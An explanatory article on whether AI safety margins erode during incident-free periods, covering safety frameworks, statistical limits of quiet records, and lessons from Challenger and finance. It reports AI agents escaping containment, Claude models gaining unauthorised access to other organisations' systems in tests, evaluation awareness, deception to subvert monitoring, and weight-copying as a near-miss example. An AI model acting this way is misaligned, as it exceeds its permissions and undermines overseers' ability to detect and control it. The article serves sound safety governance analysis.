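# Will AI safety margins erode during long periods without serious incidents?

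## What is a safety margin in AI, and what counts as its erosion?

A safety margin in AI is the amount by which the protection that developers and governments have in place against an AI system's dangers exceeds what those dangers currently require. This protection includes tests before release, safeguards built into the model, people who oversee both, and laws that require companies to maintain these measures. Erosion means that the margin shrinks. Much of the worry about erosion concerns quiet periods, stretches of deployment with no publicly known serious incident, because people who go a long time without an accident may conclude that they never needed so much protection.

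The idea of a safety margin comes from engineering, where designers keep a structure's strength well above its load. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) defines the margin more carefully. It treats load and strength as uncertain quantities, each with its own probability distribution, and the margin as the probability that load stays below strength. Even so, nuclear specialists writing for the OECD called safety margin "a fuzzy term", because everyone agrees that it is a distance between two values but people disagree about which two values to use.

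The nuclear project began with a worry that also applies to AI. Plant operators were raising power output, extending reactors' lives and burning fuel for longer. Even if each change met every regulatory requirement, several together could reduce the safety margin by more than the sum of their separate effects.

### Two ways for a margin to shrink

A safety margin (M) is the protection in place (P) minus the protection that the current risk requires (R). It shrinks when P falls or R rises. Suppose a developer spends 1,000 expert hours testing each new model for dangerous abilities, and a competent job takes 800. The margin is then 200 hours.

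| Case | Hours spent (P) | Hours needed (R) | Margin (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Managers cut testing | 850 | 800 | 50 |
| Testing stays the same, the next model is more capable | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Both happen | 850 | 950 | −100 |
| Managers cut testing after finding that 600 hours are enough | 850 | 600 | 250 |

Cutting the hours is an example of loosening, which means that somebody weakens a threshold, a safeguard, a staffing level or a rule. Leaving the hours unchanged while the model improves is an example of falling behind. Either way the margin falls from 200 hours to 50, but only loosening requires a decision, which an outsider could find and date. Falling behind may well be the larger danger because capabilities are now growing so fast.

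The last row shows that relaxing a rule does not always count as erosion. R is an estimate, and it is sometimes too high. A developer that discovers this can cut testing and still have a wider margin than it previously thought it had.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to include a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out everything a model can do, and safeguards that somebody circumvents or switches off. Signatories must also describe the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office before release. However, the text specifies the margin's size only as "appropriate for the systemic risk", so a signatory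 could narrow its margin from one model to the next and still argue that it had complied.

### What can erode, and how it would show

Three kinds of protection matter most here: evaluation thresholds, oversight staffing and regulatory stringency.

Evaluation thresholds are part of frontier safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards, and eight set conditions for halting development.

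OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties required safeguards to capability thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. The "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. If a model reaches it, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores set in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, can order deeper studies with outside experts, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

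A developer can loosen such a system by raising the threshold, weakening the safeguards attached to it, or testing less often or less thoroughly. Changes to the written policy are fairly easy to see. Signatories of the European Commission's chapter must attach a changelog explaining how and why they changed their framework. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

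The effort behind a test is harder to observe. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal to adapt bank regulation to AI, suggests a measure built on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses:

weighted hours = sum over evaluators of (hours × independence × access)

Testing hours are multiplied by weights for independence and access, each at most 1. The access weight is 1.0 for an evaluator who can inspect the model's internals, 0.7 for one who can retrain it, and 0.2 for one who can only send it ordinary queries. A thousand hours of fully independent testing therefore count as 1,000 with complete access but only 200 through ordinary queries. By restricting access, a developer could lose four-fifths of the value of its testing without reducing the hours. Mehta acknowledges that the weights are placeholders, and nobody has calibrated them, but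 they illustrate why hours alone can mislead.

Staffing means the people in companies and government who do the checking. Headcount alone is a poor measure of it, since a safety team can keep its size and lose its say over releases. Workload matters too. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's chapter backed a target of 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for everyone implementing the AI Act. A unit of 100 people overseeing ten models has ten people per model. If the number of models grows to fifty and the staff stays the same, it has two per model. That decline would show up in inspection hours per model but not in total headcount.

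Regulatory stringency is how strict the law is, which depends on whom it covers, what they must do, how soon, and the penalty for failing to comply. Deadlines are the easiest part to measure because they are numbers. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the legislature later extended the 15 days to 30, or postponed a start date, the loosening would be easy to date. A law can also fall behind the technology without any change to its wording. The Californian law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it would not cover a model that reached the same abilities with less computation than that. The legislature seems to have foreseen this, because it told the state's Department of Technology to reassess the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

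### Serious incidents and near misses

A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes or enables major real harm, or escapes its developer's control. A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. For example, an AI agent tries to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server, and a monitor stops it in time. The two differ in their outcome, which may depend a good deal on luck. A near miss can provide the same information as a serious incident.

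Lawmakers define serious incidents differently, and the definition affects how quiet a period looks. The EU AI Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) criticises the definition's terms as vague. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets reporting deadlines of two days for a disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The theft of a model's weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. In California, stolen weights are a critical safety incident only if death or bodily injury results. California's definition is wider in one respect, since it includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert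 monitoring, even if no harm follows. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The same year might therefore count as quiet under California's definition but not under the EU's. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, AI agents under evaluation broke out of containment and compromised another organisation's systems. Under the broad definition, which includes escape from a developer's control, that incident ended any quiet period that came before it.

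### Four explanations for a loosened rule

When a company or government relaxes a rule after a long quiet period, the most obvious explanation is complacency. People see that nothing has gone wrong and infer that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Sociologists call a slow form of this the normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a safety standard come to seem normal because nothing bad follows. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI laboratories are prone to it, because each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards at the next. On their account, this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

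But some rules deserve to be dropped. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The chairs who drafted the European Commission's chapter had five to fifteen companies in mind. On publication, they warned that the figure might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier, and asked the Commission to consider updating it. A higher figure would look like loosening, but it would count as learning rather than erosion, because the case for it rests on a design fault and would be just as good after a year full of accidents. Companies also cite design faults to explain some of their own changes. Anthropic (2023) lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six in October 2024, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality testing.

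Competition can lead a company to drop safeguards it still believes in because a rival has released a similar model without them. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

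Finally, oversight may weaken when a new government takes power or the current one changes its mind. Mehta points to the revocation of the 2023 US executive order on AI and to the 2025 conversion of the federal safety institute into CAISI, which has a narrower remit. Political decisions can also restore oversight quickly. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, then reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph.

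Each explanation implies its own calendar.

| Explanation | When rules should loosen | What else should be visible |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | After long quiet, and more often the longer it lasts, with tightening after a serious incident | No new technical evidence behind the change; near misses alter little |
| Learning | Soon after new test results, an audit or trouble in applying the rule, whatever the incident record | Changes in both directions, including tighter rules in quiet periods |
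| Competition | Around rivals' releases and a company's own launches | Similar changes at several companies in short order |
| Political change | After elections, new appointments or shifts in foreign policy | Many rules moving together, in government first |

These predictions overlap in practice. Barkett and colleagues propose a test in which researchers classify every revision of the companies' frameworks by whether it follows new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest normalisation. This would help to identify learning, but it would not separate complacency from competition, because a revision made the week after a rival's launch counts as normalisation even if the company would have made it during a run of accidents. Researchers would have to compare long quiet periods with short ones under similar competitive pressure to isolate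 complacency.

Loosening or tightening a rule does not by itself show whether a safety margin has eroded, since an organisation can learn that a rule was too strict as well as too lax. Tightening after an accident does not prove that people had been complacent, because the accident is itself new information. Responses to near misses and bad test results are better evidence, because an organisation that is learning should act on them before anyone gets hurt. Barkett and colleagues concede that the revisions and resignations on record so far are consistent both with normalisation and with organisations adapting under difficult conditions.

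### Why finance is the usual comparison

Economists call behaviour procyclical when it moves with the cycle, so that caution falls in good times and rises after losses. Countercyclical behaviour does the opposite, building up protection in good times, when it is cheapest and least popular. If the complacency explanation is right, AI safeguards are procyclical.

Finance is the usual comparison because bankers and regulators have faced this problem and built tools to counter it. After the 2008 crisis, regulators introduced the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must hold as credit builds up and may use in a downturn. Mehta sees two pre-2008 failings repeated in AI governance: discovering a risk did not ensure that anyone acted on it, and reviewing firms one at a time missed risks building up across all of them.

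The comparison has limits, several of which Mehta lists. An auditor can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but AI capability has no balance sheet. Markets continuously reprice a bank's risk, but not an AI laboratory's. A central bank can flood a failing financial system with money, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for an AI system that has spread out of control. Mehta's cycle also follows the pace of AI progress rather than the accident record. Safeguards tighten when capabilities surge and relax when progress slows, so "calm" means slow progress, and a year of rapid improvement would count as a boom even if it passed without incidents.

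## How much does a period without serious incidents tell us about risk?

A quiet period is evidence of safety, but usually weak evidence. If AI systems were likely to cause a serious incident every month, a year without one would be very surprising, so a quiet year makes that possibility less credible. METR (2026) reasoned this way when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

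A company that relaxes its safety margins a little after a long period without serious incidents is therefore not necessarily complacent. Whether it is depends on how much evidence such a period gives that the risk is low, which we can estimate roughly with simple probability.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial of a system has the same probability p of failure, and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

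(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance, so statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound. After 300 clean trials, the bound is one failure in 100 trials.

The same rule works for time. After T years without a serious incident, the upper bound is 3/T incidents a year, so three such years rule out only rates above one a year. It would take 15 years to rule out rates above one every five years, and 150 to rule out rates above one every fifty.

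Counting conversations instead of years gives a much larger sample, but it can still miss rare or catastrophic failures. In June 2026 OpenAI tried to predict model behaviour before release by simulating deployment with about 1.3 million conversations. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026), an online essay, puts the lowest rate the method can measure at about one in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, a behaviour that rare would still occur 5,000 times a day. Conversations also aren't independent trials. The same model answers all of them, so one newly discovered way around its safeguards could work in millions of conversations at once. And a catastrophe may require conditions that ordinary conversations never include, such as a skilled attacker with a stolen copy of the model.

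Software engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Safety-critical aircraft software is supposed to have less than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could avoid the problem.

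Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if an assessor starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for a time t without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t. More generally, its chance of surviving a further time s is t/(t + s). Three years without a serious incident would therefore give a 75% chance of a fourth, and a regulator who wanted to be 99% sure of avoiding one in the next year would need a record of 99 years without one.

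### A worked example

The rule of three gives a ceiling on the risk, but an organisation deciding how much to spend on safety needs to know how likely the different possibilities below it are. Suppose AI causes either 0.02 serious incidents a year (one every fifty years) or 0.2 (one every five), and a regulator considers the two equally likely. The chance of T quiet years is e^(−rate × T). For three years, that is 94% at the lower rate and 55% at the higher one. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of the higher rate:

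(0.5 × 0.55) / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.94) ≈ 0.37

Three years without a serious incident lower the probability of the dangerous hypothesis from 50% to about 37%. A single incident during those years would have raised it to about 85%. The incident-free period has a smaller effect because it is more likely than not under either hypothesis. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. An optimist who began at 10% would end at 6% and a pessimist who began at 90% would end at 84%, so they would still disagree widely.

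Even so, a modest revision to a risk estimate can change a decision. Suppose a serious incident does $1 billion of harm, and a developer could halve the incident rate by buying a new safeguard for $50 million a year.

| Quiet evidence that counts | Probability of the higher rate | Expected incidents a year | Yearly value of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.110 | $55 million |
| Four months | 48.5% | 0.107 | $54 million |
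| Three years | 37% | 0.086 | $43 million |
| Ten years | 14% | 0.046 | $23 million |

The safeguard is worth buying at the start but not after three years without a serious incident, so declining it then would be a reasonable response to the evidence. But if only the last four months of the record apply to the current generation of models, the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 48.5%, and the safeguard is still worth buying. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much of the record still applies.

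### Old evidence goes stale

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The tasks are mostly in software. At this pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so most of a three-year record without serious incidents would come from models that could do far less than today's.

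One rough way to allow for this is to halve the weight of evidence each time the horizon doubles. A quiet month then counts as half a month after 3.6 months and as a quarter of a month after 7.2 months. With these weights, even an endless quiet period counts as only about 5.2 months of fresh evidence. In the example above, that would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 48%. The choice to halve is arbitrary, and lessons about how people use AI may age more slowly than lessons about what AI can do. But if evidence loses value at any steady rate like this, the total evidence from a quiet period has a limit, however long the period lasts.

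The exact doubling time matters less than one might expect. *The perilous state of frontier AI* lists METR's earlier estimates, which ranged from about seven months for 2019–2025 to about three months on data from 2025 alone. With a seven-month doubling time, the endless quiet period would be worth about ten months, and the probability would fall to 46%.

A more serious objection is that time horizons may be a poor guide to what AI does in practice. In a note on the limitations of METR's original study (METR, 2026), one of its main authors warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. How long evidence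 lasts depends on how fast the horizon grows, not on how long it is. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, a quiet period may stay informative for longer than METR's figure implies.

Barkett and colleagues want developers to treat past deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and to produce new safety evidence for each more capable generation. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic cites experience with earlier models as one of four reasons to think its current models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (a tendency to act against their developers' intentions) that nobody has noticed. The other three are experience with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic also acknowledges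 that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case experience with smaller models would be a poor guide.

### Why the record may look better than it should

Some incidents go undetected. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a fourth case, from January, which was found only in August while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other case as severe. Detection was also slow at OpenAI, where agents were active for weeks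 before anyone noticed them.

The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose quiet weeks in public use reassured METR in March. METR's statement was still correct, because it was about public deployment and the break-in happened in a test, but nobody knew about the break-in at the time. In the worked example, three years without a known serious incident lower the probability of the higher rate to 37% if all serious incidents become known, but only to 43% if half of them do.

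A period without serious incidents also tells us little about how bad the next one could be. Statisticians call harm heavy-tailed when a few extreme events account for most of the total. If a technology does $1 million of harm in each of 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year, its average harm is about $101 million a year. But any given decade has a 90% chance of not including the bad year, and someone who judged by such a decade would underestimate the average a hundredfold. The rule of three doesn't help here because it bounds only the frequency of failures, not their size.

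In the most extreme case, nobody would be left to record the event. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this biases estimates of extinction risk ("anthropic" here refers to observers, not the company). Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening and people survive it one time in ten. Then only 9% of the histories with survivors contain the catastrophe, and the survivors would think it much less likely than it was. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that this is a bias in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The disagreement matters little for most AI incidents, which would leave plenty of people to record them.

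Sometimes a period passes without serious incidents because the safeguards are working. Suppose that attackers make two serious attempts a year to misuse a model, and that a safeguard stops 95% of them. There would be an average of 0.1 serious incidents a year, and a 74% chance of none in three years. A model that faces an average of one attempt every ten years, with a useless safeguard, has the same chance. If the developer removed the safeguard, the first model would have an 86% chance of a serious incident within a year, while the second model's risk would stay the same. Nobody could distinguish these two cases from the incident record alone, but they could with a log of near misses, because the first safeguard would have blocked about six attempts in three years.

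The earlier calculation about the $50 million safeguard would change if the safeguard had already been running during the three quiet years. The expected 0.086 incidents a year would then be the rate with the safeguard in place. Removing it would double that rate, so keeping it would be worth about $86 million a year. The same quiet record can therefore justify not buying a new safeguard without justifying the removal of an existing one. A safeguard that depends on human attention may also weaken during a quiet period. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* gives the example of a car that errs too rarely to keep its driver alert.

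A safeguard that fails without consequences may still be necessary. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automated filters that look for dangerous material) that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Even if the gap did no harm, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about 3.3 incidents a year. It would also matter whether anyone dangerous had tried to exploit the gap.

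Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment tests, and METR pointed to some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists the same problem among its limitations. A deployment without incidents doesn't solve this problem, because a model that would misbehave only when it had a good opportunity would have the same clean record as a trustworthy one until that opportunity came. By Bayes' rule, that record doesn't change the relative odds of the two.

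### Low risk because of limited capabilities

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

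The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. However, the company redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

Their explanation matters for anyone who wants to loosen a rule after a quiet period. If the risk is low because models lack certain abilities, it will rise as models gain those abilities, even if every safeguard stays in place. The safeguards will then fall behind, and nobody could predict this from the quiet record alone. Anthropic has already raised its own rating of the risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from models deployed as of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company's rating for misalignment was "low".

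Establishing what models cannot do is also becoming hard. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

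### When loosening is justified

For frequent, minor and visible failures, the operating record can be enough to estimate the risk. If staff check all 30,000 varied refund requests handled by a customer-service model and find no errors, the rule of three puts its error rate below about one in 10,000. The company could then reasonably check fewer requests, as long as the model and the mix of requests stay the same.

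For rare and severe dangers, a developer needs more direct evidence, ideally from testing whether a safeguard is redundant. Suppose a developer runs two filters against requests for help with biological weapons and wants to drop one. Testers could switch that filter off in a closed environment and send 3,000 varied attacks. If the remaining safeguards stop them all, probably no more than one in 1,000 such attacks would get through. The rule of three is much more useful here than on the incident record, because the developer can easily repeat the trials and run them on the current model. But the bound covers only attacks like those in the test, and real attackers will look for others.

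The developer can multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards only if the safeguards fail independently. Two filters that each miss one attack in 1,000 would then together miss one in a million, but filters that learned from similar data may well miss the same attacks. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to multiplying failure rates for backup programs, since showing that two programs fail independently would take as much testing as showing that the whole system is safe.

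A capability test can also justify loosening a safeguard if it shows that the model lacks the ability the safeguard is meant to contain. The test has to be hard enough to find the model's limits, and METR's 38 tasks were not hard enough for Mythos 5. A developer should repeat the test for the next model. A developer may also replace an old safeguard with one that performs better in a direct comparison.

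The strength of evidence a developer needs depends on the consequences of being wrong. A developer that reduces monitoring for 1% of users can watch for near misses and restore the old level of monitoring within hours. But it cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so even a long period without serious incidents would be a poor reason to publish them.

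## Why do organisations relax safeguards when nothing goes wrong?

People who learn from experience tend to underrate disasters that they have rarely or never seen. Safeguards also cost organisations money every year, while nobody sees the accidents they prevent. Both encourage organisations to relax safeguards after a long period without accidents, whether or not the evidence justifies it. But this doesn't always happen, and airlines became far safer over decades even as crashes grew rarer.

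### Rare dangers and small samples

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 100 students at the Technion in Israel chose between pairs of options for real money, at two cents a point. In one pair, they could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better, since the gamble lost 3.2 points on average. The choice resembles a decision about a safeguard, which involves a small certain loss and protects against a large one that probably won't happen.

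Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice that counted. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Only 25 students in each group faced this pair, but the results for the other five pairs also fitted the idea that people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight. The gap between the groups averaged 36 percentage points and was statistically significant in five of the six pairs.

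Part of the explanation is that the students typically pressed the buttons only 15 times in total, or about seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 10% risk has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. In the pair described above, 12 of the 25 students saw the large loss less often than its true frequency, and all 12 chose the gamble. Six of the other 13 also chose it. Recent draws also counted for more than early ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

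Psychologists disagree about how much small samples explain people's tendency to underweight rare events. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that the students had weighed what they saw normally but had seen too few rare events. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) argue that people underweight rare events even after accounting for this sampling error. If people have only seen too few accidents, pooling accident records across an industry should correct the mistake. If they also neglect dangers they know about, better records will help less, and an organisation may need rules that don't depend on how worried its staff feel.

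Feedback can change people's behaviour quickly. In later experiments by Ido Erev and others, people chose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. Most began by taking the certain loss, but switched to the gamble after fewer than five rounds.

The stakes in these experiments were tiny, and a company with a risk department has more information than a student choosing between two buttons. The experiments also provide some support for loosening safeguards, because people who only read about a rare danger tend to give it too much weight. Safeguards adopted in response to a frightening description may therefore start out too strict, and some of the later relaxation could be a correction.

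### When a narrow escape looks like a success

Near misses often reassure people, although they should serve as warnings when accidents are rare. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of an uncrewed spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission ended in success, failure, or a near miss that avoided failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed.

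In a second set of studies, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided how much risk of wheel damage to accept. As Dillon and Tinsley describe in their online supplement, everybody saw the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a sensible use of evidence did not account for the results, although each safe passage is a small reason to think the risk is lower. The near-miss group felt safer without necessarily lowering its estimate of the probability of failure. An organisation could therefore leave the probability in its risk assessment unchanged and still behave as though the danger had shrunk.

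Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes research in which risk professionals, as well as members of the public, took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes such choices to base-rate neglect, which means focusing on the details of one case and ignoring how often similar cases end badly.

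However, the effect depends on the kind of near miss. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an AIHA trade publication, explains a distinction that Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin draw between resilient and vulnerable near misses. If a hurricane leaves a house untouched, the owner may see it as a disaster that did not happen (a resilient near miss) and prepare less for the next one. If the same storm also drops a tree on an empty car next door, the owner is more likely to see it as a disaster that almost happened (a vulnerable near miss) and does not cut back on precautions.

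Evidence from real storms is more mixed than the experiments suggest. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two 1996 hurricanes, Bertha and Fran. Dow and Cutter examined whether people in South Carolina would ignore warnings about Fran after Bertha missed the state, and found no such "cry wolf" effect.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from her study of the disaster, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The book describes a long series of near misses that engineers noticed, recorded and discussed.

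Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's boosters. The designers expected that hot gas would never damage these rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had damaged one. They investigated, decided that the damaged ring would still have sealed the joint, and approved the next flight. Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged the increased risk, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched. The amount of damage they had accepted then became the starting point for the next review.

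The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, objected to NASA's use of the term "safety factor". On one earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through its radius. Tests suggested that the ring would fail only if the damage was three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that the design allowed for no erosion at all. If a bridge is supposed to carry a load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor left. NASA had counted the ring's distance from failure as its margin, rather than the amount by which protection exceeded the requirement.

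The flight record did not justify much confidence either. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the disaster, which by the rule of three ruled out only failure rates above about one in eight. Feynman reported that NASA managers put the risk at around one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. Two of the shuttle's 135 missions ultimately ended in disaster.

On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, argued against flying in freezing weather. Barkett and colleagues emphasise that NASA had once required evidence that a launch was safe, but now the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. Their evidence was incomplete, because gas had leaked past a ring on one warm day as well as on a cold one. Vaughan concluded that the managers who overruled them had followed the normal rules for technical arguments and sincerely believed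 the launch was safe. If she is right, stricter compliance with those rules would not have saved *Challenger*.

Warnings can also get lost inside an organisation. During the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had made a similar mistake. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wrote memos asking for clearer instructions, but these never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Dividing work into departments and levels is enough to keep a warning from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything.

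### Cutting until something breaks

William Starbuck and Frances Milliken put more weight on cost in *Challenger: Fine-tuning the Odds until Something Breaks* (1988). Engineers tend to build in extra protection, and managers are supposed to find waste. After each success, any protection that wasn't needed looks like waste, so managers trim it. The next success seems to prove them right. Starbuck and Milliken argue that this fine-tuning lowers the chance of success a little each time and stops only when a serious failure occurs.

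An organisation's safety record gives little warning that its risk is rising. Suppose an organisation has a 0.5% chance of a disaster in its first year, then cuts its safeguards after every year without one, doubling its risk each time. By the sixth year the risk is 16%, which is 32 times the original figure. Yet 85% of such organisations would reach the sixth year without a disaster, and could truthfully say that none of their cuts had caused one.

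The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) offered a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, picturing an organisation moving inside a space with three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, has more work than its staff can do if it crosses the second, and has an accident if it crosses the third. Managers avoid bankruptcy by saving money, and staff avoid overwork by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both responses push the organisation towards the accident boundary.

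People get constant feedback about costs and workload but little about safety, because they may not know where the accident boundary is until they cross it. Rasmussen thought that several layers of protection could make this worse. If one layer fails and another holds, no accident happens, and staff may never notice the failure. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, similarly argues that organisations can measure performance over the short term but can judge safety only indirectly and over a long time.

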